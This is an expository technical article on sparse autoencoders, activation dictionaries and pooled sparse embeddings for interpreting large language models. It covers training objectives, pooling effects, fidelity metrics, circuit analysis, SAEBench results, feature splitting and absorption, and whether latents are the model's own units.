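# Sparse embeddings and activation dictionaries for probing large language models: fidelity and cost

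## Two ways to get sparse readings from a language model

Activation dictionaries and sparse embeddings both turn the vectors inside a large language model into a short list of features that a person can read. An activation dictionary gives one list per token, while a sparse embedding gives one for a whole passage or document. Researchers use them to study how a model arrives at its output, to search and sort large collections of text, and to look for unwanted behaviour in the text models write. Both usually rest on the assumption that a vector with hundreds or thousands of non-zero entries is well approximated by a sum of a few meaningful parts.

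A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token, called the token activation. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the word "bank" has one activation after "river" and another after "savings".

Reading such a vector entry by entry works badly because a single neuron (one unit of a layer) can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart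 and colleagues, 2023) sets out as a hypothesis. A space with 512 dimensions, such as the one that paper studies in the small model Pythia-70M, has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that has learned more features than that must give some of them overlapping directions, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. The interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are present at once. If this account is right, the features still exist as directions in the space, and each activation should be a weighted sum of a small number of them.

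### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for those directions. It takes a token activation $x$ with $d$ entries, turns it into a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula is the encoder. Each of the $m$ units, or latents, has its own row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the product of that row with $x$ measures how strongly the activation points in the latent's direction. The encoder then adds a bias, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A negative bias therefore sets a threshold that the product must exceed for the latent to be active. The second formula is the decoder. Each latent has a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to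 the reconstruction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each weighted by the latent's entry in $z$, plus a constant. The columns form the dictionary, and the vector $z$ is the token's sparse code.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths of all latents, multiplied by $\lambda$, so every latent the network uses adds to the loss. Nobody specifies which features the network should find. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every dictionary direction, since otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the network any sparser.

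The sparsity penalty also pulls the strength of every latent towards zero, including those that should be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty, leaving only the reconstruction error in the loss. They used TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps an average of $k$ latents per input across a batch, so some inputs may get more than $k$ and others fewer. With TopK, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. At that size, latents often die, meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. Up to 90% of latents died in their runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary, which used them.

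A low loss is only weak evidence that the latents mean anything. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent per input by giving each activation its own latent, but this would be an uninformative lookup table. Better evidence that a latent stands for something comes from the texts on which it is active and from what changes when an experimenter removes it. The two kinds of evidence agree rather well for one latent in Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries. It is active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the probability the model gives to "s" as the next token. It skips some apostrophes, such as those in "we'll" and "don't", which have latents of their own, so the label "apostrophe" is a fair guess but slightly wrong.

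### Names and routes

The literature has no settled names for the two approaches. Cunningham and colleagues call the learned weights a feature dictionary. *SPINE* (2017) used "sparse embeddings" for dense word vectors that an autoencoder had re-coded, and *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues, 2018) applied the term to sentences. More recent papers use "SAE embeddings", "turn-averaged SAEs" and "chunk-level SAEs" for methods that all produce one sparse vector per stretch of text. Here, an activation dictionary is a large set of directions, learned from token activations, whose sparse weighted sums approximate those activations. A sparse embedding is one vector per passage or document, mostly zeros, in which each entry stands for a feature or a word. The two overlap, since most sparse embeddings are made using a dictionary. Methods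 differ in which model the researcher reads, whether the code describes a token or a passage, and whether pooling (combining many token vectors into one) comes before or after the sparse coding.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, encode first and pool afterwards. They run a document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, encode every token with an existing dictionary of 65,536 latents, and keep for each latent its highest value anywhere in the document. With $\psi$ for the encoder and its sparsity rule, and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the token activations, the embedding is

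$$v_i = \max_{t}\, \psi(x_t)_i$$

Llama is the reader model here. The code describes the document Llama reads, which a person or a quite different model may have written.

The opposite order averages the activations and encodes the average once:

$$v = \psi\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\right)$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains a dictionary on activations averaged over each turn of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. An average has as many entries as a single activation, so the architecture and training code can stay the same, but the dictionary has to be retrained. When Der and colleagues fed averages to a dictionary trained on single tokens, the error was 0.355 of the average's squared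 length, compared with 0.097 for a dictionary trained on averages. Averages lie in a part of the activation space that single-token training data hardly covers.

A third method starts from a dense embedding, the single vector that a separate model produces for a text so that similar texts have nearby vectors. Trifonov and colleagues took sentence vectors of 500 entries and solved for a dictionary of 2,000 directions, allowing each sentence to use at most $k$ of them. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the output of a model built for document search. Autoencoders for language-model interpretability usually train on individual token activations instead, as *Latent Terms* (2026) notes. Sparse coding of a dense embedding cannot recover information that the embedding model lost when it compressed the text.

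You can also get a sparse reading without a learned dictionary. A language model's last step converts a vector into one score for each word in its vocabulary. SPLADE, a family of search models, pools these scores into a sparse vector in which each entry corresponds to a word. The oldest related method is the bag of words, which counts the words in a document without regard to context. Jiang and colleagues class it among the traditional sparse and interpretable embeddings.

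### What pooling changes

The order of encoding and pooling can determine whether a latent appears in the embedding. For example, in a text of eight tokens, a latent's input (the product of its encoder row with the activation) might be 2.0 on one token and 0 on the other seven, and its threshold might be 0.5. If the encoder runs on each token, the latent's value is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 on that one token and 0 on the others. The maximum over the text is 1.5, so the latent appears in the embedding. If averaging comes first, the latent's input is 2.0 / 8 = 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the latent is absent.

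For any ReLU encoder with fixed weights, pooling first can weaken or remove a latent but never strengthen it, because ReLU is convex and so the code of an average can never exceed the average of the codes. A latent with an input of 0.6 on all eight tokens comes out at 0.1 either way, but pooling first weakens or removes a brief, strong signal, such as a name or a single rude word.

Under TopK the comparison can reverse, because only the $k$ latents with the largest inputs are kept. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the text has eight tokens. A latent for the topic of insurance has an input of 1.0 on every token, and eight other latents, each for a particular word, have an input of 3.0 on a different token and 0 elsewhere. If TopK is applied to each token, it selects a word latent every time and never the insurance latent. If the inputs are averaged first, the insurance latent is still at 1.0 but each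 word latent drops to 0.375, so TopK selects the insurance latent. Der and colleagues similarly describe averaging as a low-pass filter that keeps what is steady across a span and discards detail specific to single tokens. A dictionary trained on averages can also learn lower thresholds than one trained on tokens, so the value of 0.25 in the first example could still exceed the threshold.

Other losses occur in either order. Below are the codes of two four-token texts for two latents, one labelled "refund" and the other "refusal".

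| | Text 1: refund | Text 1: refusal | Text 2: refund | Text 2: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In Text 1 the two latents are active on the same token, as they might be where a shop refuses a refund. In Text 2 they are active on different tokens, as they might be where a text mentions a refund at the start and a refusal of something at the end. Maximum, mean and sum pooling each give the two texts identical vectors. Moving all the activity in Text 1 to the third token would not change its pooled vector either. The pooled vector records which latents were active and how strongly, but not where they were active or which were active on the same token.

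Taking the maximum hides whether a latent was active on one token or on all of them. Taking the mean hides whether it was strongly active on a few tokens or weakly active on many: a value of 2.0 on one token of eight and a value of 0.25 on all eight both average to 0.25. There is little evidence on which rule is better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried both for predicting the properties of texts in *SAEBench*, a test suite for sparse autoencoders, and chose the mean because it was slightly more accurate. Der and colleagues found by inspection that summing gave far more reliable lists of a turn's high-level traits than the maximum did, while Jiang and colleagues use the maximum throughout.

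People accept these losses because storing a code for every token takes more space as the text gets longer. One answer that Der and colleagues examine has 351 tokens. At 128 active latents per token, its codes hold about 45,000 non-zero entries, compared with about 128 in the turn-averaged code.

### How researchers score a sparse code

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero entries in a code, averaged over inputs. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing dictionaries at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many other scores change with it. Methods count L0 over different amounts of text, so an L0 of 128 means 128 latents per token in one method and 128 for a 500-token passage in another.

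The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well the decoded code matches its input:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average input. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a model that always returned the average would score 0. Papers often report an error instead, but they define it in different ways. The normalised error in Gao and colleagues is 1 minus the FVE. Der and colleagues divide by the squared length of the inputs without first subtracting the average. That denominator is larger whenever the average input isn't zero, so an error of 0.1 on their scale means an FVE of at most 0.9, and possibly much less.

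For loss recovered, the experimenter puts the reconstruction back into the running model in place of the original activation and looks at how well the model still predicts the next token. Prediction quality is the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. In the form that *Shaped SAEs* (2026) gives,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{rec}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

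where $CE_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $CE_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. With losses of 3.0, 3.45 and 12.0 the score is 8.55 / 9, or 95%.

The fraction of loss recovered makes reconstructions look better than they are. Its baseline is the model with the activation set to zero, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The second figure is a much better measure of how much the missing 1.8% matters.

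An automated label score concerns single latents. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a language model sees passages in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A language model acting as judge then gets the description and 14 unmarked passages in mixed order: two in which the latent is at its strongest, two drawn from its other activations with a preference for stronger ones, and ten drawn at random. It predicts which of them activate the latent. The score, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it for $M$ passages, is the share of correct predictions:

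$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\,[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

If the latent is inactive in all ten random passages, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on 10 of 14, or 71%. A score of 0.84 is less impressive against that baseline than against 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues used an older protocol that measures the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths, so its scores can't be compared directly with these. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

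Gao and colleagues illustrate a subtler weakness with a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" does well on the older kind of score because it covers every case where the latent is active, even though it also covers many where the latent is inactive. Random test passages seldom include these near misses, so the score seldom reflects that the description is too broad.

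*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether small differences in these scores are meaningful by running the SAEBench tests five times on one unchanged dictionary. The label score was fairly repeatable, with an average of 0.839, and two single runs would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. But when dictionaries differed only in one design setting, their differences in label score could not be distinguished from training noise. No quality score separated dictionaries as cleanly as plain reconstruction error did. Reconstruction error is therefore the most repeatable measure available, but its repeatability is little evidence that it measures the right thing.

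### Four senses of fidelity

A sparse code can be called "faithful" to the vector, to the model's output, to the information a classifier can extract, or to the causal steps of the computation. A code that is faithful in one of these senses may not be faithful in the others.

FVE measures fidelity to the vector and weights errors in every direction equally, but the model's later layers rely on some directions more than others. A small error in one of those directions can do more damage than a large error elsewhere, so FVE can disagree with loss recovered, which measures fidelity to the output. For example, Gao and colleagues found that at the same reconstruction error, TopK dictionaries disturbed the model's predictions less than dictionaries with other sparsity rules did.

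Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can detect a known property of a text from a few latents. In Karvonen and colleagues' procedure, the experimenter takes labeled texts (biographies labeled by profession, for example), averages each latent over the tokens, picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, and fits a linear classifier only to those. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that one latent nearly matches the concept. Sparse probing can also rank dictionaries differently than reconstruction does. In SAEBench, Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest a small dictionary of general features inside a larger one, scored best on sparse probing but slightly worse than other dictionaries on the traditional measures of sparsity and reconstruction. A classifier may also detect a property that has no effect on the model's later computation.

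Causal fidelity takes an intervention to establish. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, and a second version with Vanessa in place of Bob. They recorded the latents on both runs and then edited the activations of the first run, moving chosen latents to their values from the second:

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

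Here $F$ is the set of chosen latents, $c_j$ and $\bar{c}_j$ are a latent's strengths on the two runs, and $f_j$ is its direction. The test measures how few edits are needed to bring the model's prediction close to that of the Vanessa sentence. This took fewer and smaller edits with dictionary latents than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Because the formula adds a difference to the original $x$, it leaves the error term (the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct) unchanged, and this term still affects the output. Any map of a circuit (a chain of latents that together produce a behaviour) therefore has to account for the error term.

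Sparse embeddings can meet only some of these standards. For a code made from an average or a finished embedding, FVE measures closeness to that one vector, so it can be high even if every individual token has been lost. Loss recovered needs a reconstruction for each position, but a turn-averaged code can supply only the same vector for every token in the turn, and a maximum over tokens does not decode to any activation the model produced. Classifier tests suit token dictionaries and sparse embeddings equally well, provided the token codes are pooled first. Causal claims are the most restricted, especially with a reader model. When Jiang and colleagues run text written by Grok-4 through Llama, the latents describe features of the text as Llama represents it, but they don't show the computation inside Grok-4 that produced the text.

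## What a token-level dictionary preserves of the computation

Token-level codes keep most of what a researcher needs to follow a computation through the model. Each active latent has a token position, a layer and a strength, and the decoder can turn an edited code back into a vector that the model can continue running from. Subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation gives exactly what the dictionary missed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) reports that this error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in its dictionaries for Pythia-70M.

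A code at one layer doesn't record how the model produced the vector, including which earlier tokens its attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) drew on. The error term doesn't contain this either, since it is only what the code leaves unreconstructed in that one vector.

### Putting the reconstruction back

The substitution test checks whether the error term, the part of an activation missing from its reconstruction, affects the model's predictions. The experimenter passes each token's reconstruction to the next layer and compares the next-token loss with that of the unmodified model. The two runs differ only in the error term, so any increase in loss comes from removing it. The loss-recovered score is based on this comparison.

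Scores near 100% are common. A GPT-2 dictionary in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains 99.1% of the variance and scores 98.0% on cross-entropy. But cross-entropy scores depend heavily on the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues replace the activations with zeros, while Makelov and colleagues argue for using the average activation, which usually raises the loss less. In the earlier example, where the loss rose from 3.0 to 3.45, switching from a zero baseline with a loss of 12.0 to an average-activation baseline with a loss of 7.5 would lower the score from 95% to 90%.

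The test also measures only the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes dictionaries that Braun and colleagues trained to pass it by minimising the difference between the model's predictions with and without the substitution. At the same L0, these dictionaries raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary dictionaries did. But when Braun and colleagues trained on the output alone, different random starting points gave different latents, and the later layers computed the output differently. A reconstruction can therefore preserve the model's predictions while changing the computation that produces them.

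Larger dictionaries leave less out, but some error may remain at any size. The same survey gives a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The unexplained share of the variance is $0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$ for $m$ latents, or about 31% at 16,000 latents and 22% at a million. It never falls below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation. The errors are also systematic. Larger dictionaries do badly in largely the same contexts as smaller ones, and a linear regression on the activation predicts the squared length of the error with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. This is a good reason to keep the error term in any account of the computation.

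### A circuit with latents as nodes

Marks and colleagues kept the error term in their circuits, which show how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject. They trained dictionaries on three kinds of vector in each layer: the attention output, the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately) and the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer. Each latent at each token position became a node in a graph. Each error term also became a single node, holding the whole vector left over after the dictionary's reconstruction.

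The analysis starts with a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$ for the behaviour of interest, here $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. To measure how much a node $a$ matters, the experimenter runs the model on the first input but gives $a$ the value it has on the second. The change in the score is the node's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

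Doing this for every latent would take one run per latent, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with the node:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of a latent's strength, and the latent goes from 0 to 2 between the two inputs, the estimated effect is 1.0. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate is too low in some of the earliest parts of the model, so for their circuits Marks and colleagues used a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, then selected the links between nodes in a similar way.

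To check a circuit $C$, they fixed every node outside it at its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ the score with every node at its average. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. They measured this from layer 2 onwards, because nodes in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words that the test sentences may not contain.

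That comparison favors the latents because one error node contains an entire vector, while one neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore also deleted the error nodes. Deleting those in the residual stream severely reduced the model's performance, so the small circuits work partly because of nodes that nobody can interpret. Deleting those in attention and the MLPs did less harm.

One example is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" despite the plural noun in between. Raising the threshold reduced the graph to 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and carry the number information to the end of the clause. The account is plausible and easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness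 was only 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

Attribution graphs, a later variant, replace each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the MLP. At every token and layer, the researcher adds an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. The patched model then behaves exactly like the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only on the prompt used to compute the error terms. The error terms guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the transcoders are accurate.

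The replacement score is more informative. It measures the share of influence from input to output that travels through latents without passing through an error node. For an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a score of 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several layers. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence ran through errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches about 0.8 on the much smaller GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged that they gained a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the method also freezes attention patterns at their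 values for the prompt, so a graph can show information moving from one token to another but can't explain why the model attended to the source token.

### Testing a proposed link

The links in these graphs are estimates, and testing one requires an intervention. Suppose a graph shows latent A at the subject influencing latent B at the end of the clause. The experimenter changes A, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether B and the final prediction change as expected. If changing A no longer changes the prediction when B is held at its original value, then A affects the prediction through B.

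The edit has to leave the error term unchanged, as Cunningham and colleagues' edits did. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that if the experimenter decoded the edited code and put the result into the model, the measured effect would mix the edit with the damage from losing the error term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) deals with this by computing the error on the original input and holding it fixed. Its dictionaries for 26 layers had 425,984 latents in total, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them differed between the two versions of any one example, which narrows the search.

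Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend controls, such as making an edit of the same size in another direction and checking for effects on unrelated outputs. Even a clean result can mislead, as they show with a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, an activation has two entries. The first follows a concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0). An experimenter who copies the value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the first input to the second adds (1, 1) to the second activation, which becomes (0, 1). The output changes, so the experimenter may conclude that the diagonal carries the concept, even though the concept never affects the output through the second entry in normal use.

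An ablation can also make a latent look unused when the model normally uses it. If the model has two routes to the same answer, removing a latent on one of them may not change the answer.

Marks and colleagues tested this kind of editing on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A person then looked through the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The method didn't require knowing in advance which unwanted signal the classifier had picked up. The result shows that readable latents can be useful for editing a model, although the gain doesn't depend on the circuit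 being a complete account of the model.

### SAEBench

SAEBench was built mainly to test whether dictionaries that reconstruct activations better are also better for work like this. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries on activations from one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They covered seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, P-annealing and Matryoshka. The designs differ mainly in how they select which latents may be active. The suite has eight metrics, and the last column below gives the results for the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B at L0 values of 40 to 200.

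| Metric | What the test involves | Was Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The substitution test | No |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent and predicts where it is active | No |
| Sparse probing | A classifier predicts a known property from a few latents | Yes |
| Absorption | A search for gaps in the latents for a word's first letter | Yes |
| RAVEL | An edit to change one fact about a city, such as its country, but not its language | Yes |
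| Spurious correlation removal | Removal of latents so that a biased classifier ignores an unwanted signal | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removal of latents for one class, ideally without harm to classifiers for the others | Yes |
| Unlearning | Suppression of latents for biology knowledge, ideally without loss of other knowledge | No |

Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better results on other metrics. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs, yet Matryoshka led on five other metrics. Gated dictionaries recovered more of the loss than P-annealing ones but did worse on absorption. Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and the label scores, but for most designs it worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations.

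There are two reasons to be cautious about Matryoshka's lead. Its advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well. Chanin, in an audit of SAEBench, also recommends against two of the metrics that Matryoshka won, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. On synthetic data with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked an "oracle" dictionary, which contained true features at exactly the right strengths, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, Matryoshka still leads on absorption, which the audit did not test, and on a disentanglement score that passed the audit. The finding that reconstruction is a poor guide to performance on other measures doesn't depend on the two doubtful metrics.

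Readable labels also only weakly predict how well a dictionary works for steering, in which an experimenter adds a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared label scores with steering scores for 90 dictionaries on three models. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the dictionary with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The researchers then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with label scores fell to about zero.

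### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is one of two common faults of dictionaries that help explain why good reconstruction can coexist with poor latents. It occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general remains, although that may be the category the model uses.

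*A is for Absorption* (2024) found splitting in Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. It trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from one latent, then two, and so on. Accuracy for "L" jumped with a second latent, which suggests that two latents share the letter, but accuracy for "N" barely changed. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same method and counts a split when adding a latent raises the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

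The training objective can produce splitting even when the model makes no finer distinctions. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters, and a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two. More latents can therefore improve the score even when there are no more features to find. Splitting might still reflect finer distinctions that the model makes, which is how Cunningham and colleagues interpret their several apostrophe latents.

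Feature absorption leaves a general latent inactive on some tokens it should detect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case from Gemma-2-2B, where one latent detects words that begin with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but is inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word is active instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's logit (raw prediction score) for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The drop disappeared after the experimenters took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" latent, so that latent evidently encoded the first letter as well as the word.

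This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let the directions for "starts with S" and "short" be perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. On most S words the activation is $w_1$, and on "short" it is $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with one latent per feature needs both latents on "short", each at strength 1, so the penalty is 2. If the second latent writes $w_1 + w_2$, the first can stay inactive and the penalty falls to 1, with the same perfect reconstruction. If training fixes the length of each latent's direction at 1, the second latent needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41, still below 2. *C²R* (2026) extends the argument to TopK, where absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

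The reconstruction error would not reveal the gap. *A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser dictionaries, with averages of up to about 0.35. These rates come from a single spelling task and depend on hand-set thresholds, so they may not hold for other concepts. In one comparison, Matryoshka training cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

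A missing latent is weak evidence that the property is missing from the model's computation. A search for numbers could overlook dates and percentages because other latents represent them. A circuit could contain a "starts with S" node for "sand" but not for "short", even if the model handles the two words the same way.

### Are latents the model's own units?

If a dictionary had found the parts that the model itself uses, dictionaries of different sizes should agree on them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features don't break down further. In their first test, they took all the latents in a larger dictionary whose directions had no close match in a smaller one, and added them to the smaller one. This lowered the smaller dictionary's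 error by about 10%, so it had been incomplete.

A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, explained 55% of the variance in those directions with only 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time. Many of the original latents are therefore partly combinations of simpler ones. This is good evidence against treating latents as indivisible, but weaker evidence about the model, because the second dictionary describes decoder weights and nobody tested whether the model uses the simpler parts.

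The number of latents in use also depends heavily on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into parts instead of splitting its activations. When they varied the number of available parts from half to four times their main setting, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In the same comparison, the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary, so it is hard to interpret as a count of the model's features.

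Synthetic data gives a more direct check because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on those activations. BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. In a real language model, the true directions are unknown, and a researcher can't tell from the explained variance whether a dictionary has recovered nearly all of them or almost none.

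Defenders of dictionaries mostly answer that latents can be useful without being the model's own units. Leask and colleagues themselves suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) concedes that dictionaries may do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. It argues that these negative results don't carry over to discovery, where the goal is to find the concepts, as in a search for unknown biases in a model. This seems right, but it doesn't defend the claim that Leask and colleagues attack, that latents are the model's own units, because a latent can lead a researcher to an unexpected bias even if it describes the model's computation poorly.

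The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers 138 studies, makes a similar division. It separates four claims: that a dictionary recovers the underlying features, that its labels are accurate, that it shows what the model computes, and that it helps with a task. Establishing one doesn't establish the others. For the claim about computation, the survey counts latents that are merely active together as weak evidence and a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative routes.

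The survey recommends starting with an ordinary classifier to detect a known property, and with directions taken straight from the activations to control the model. In one benchmark for steering a model's output language, such directions scored 84.5 and a dictionary-based method scored 42.3, though the two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues find dictionaries more compelling when the same set of features can help answer many questions.

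This evidence suggests that latents are coordinates, some of them very good ones, and that the case for calling them the model's own units is weak. If adding a latent's direction at a given token changes the model's answer, under the right controls, that finding still holds for that direction and that input, whether or not the latent is a basic unit. Concluding from this that "the model has a feature for this" needs more support.

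### What pooling rules out

Causal results depend on knowing where a latent was active. Suppose one latent is active on singular nouns and another on plural nouns. "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the manager likes" each activate both latents once, so if the strengths are equal, pooling gives the two sentences the same values. But the correct next verb is singular in the first and plural in the second. The activations of these latents differ only in position, and the circuit for agreement consists of links between those positions.

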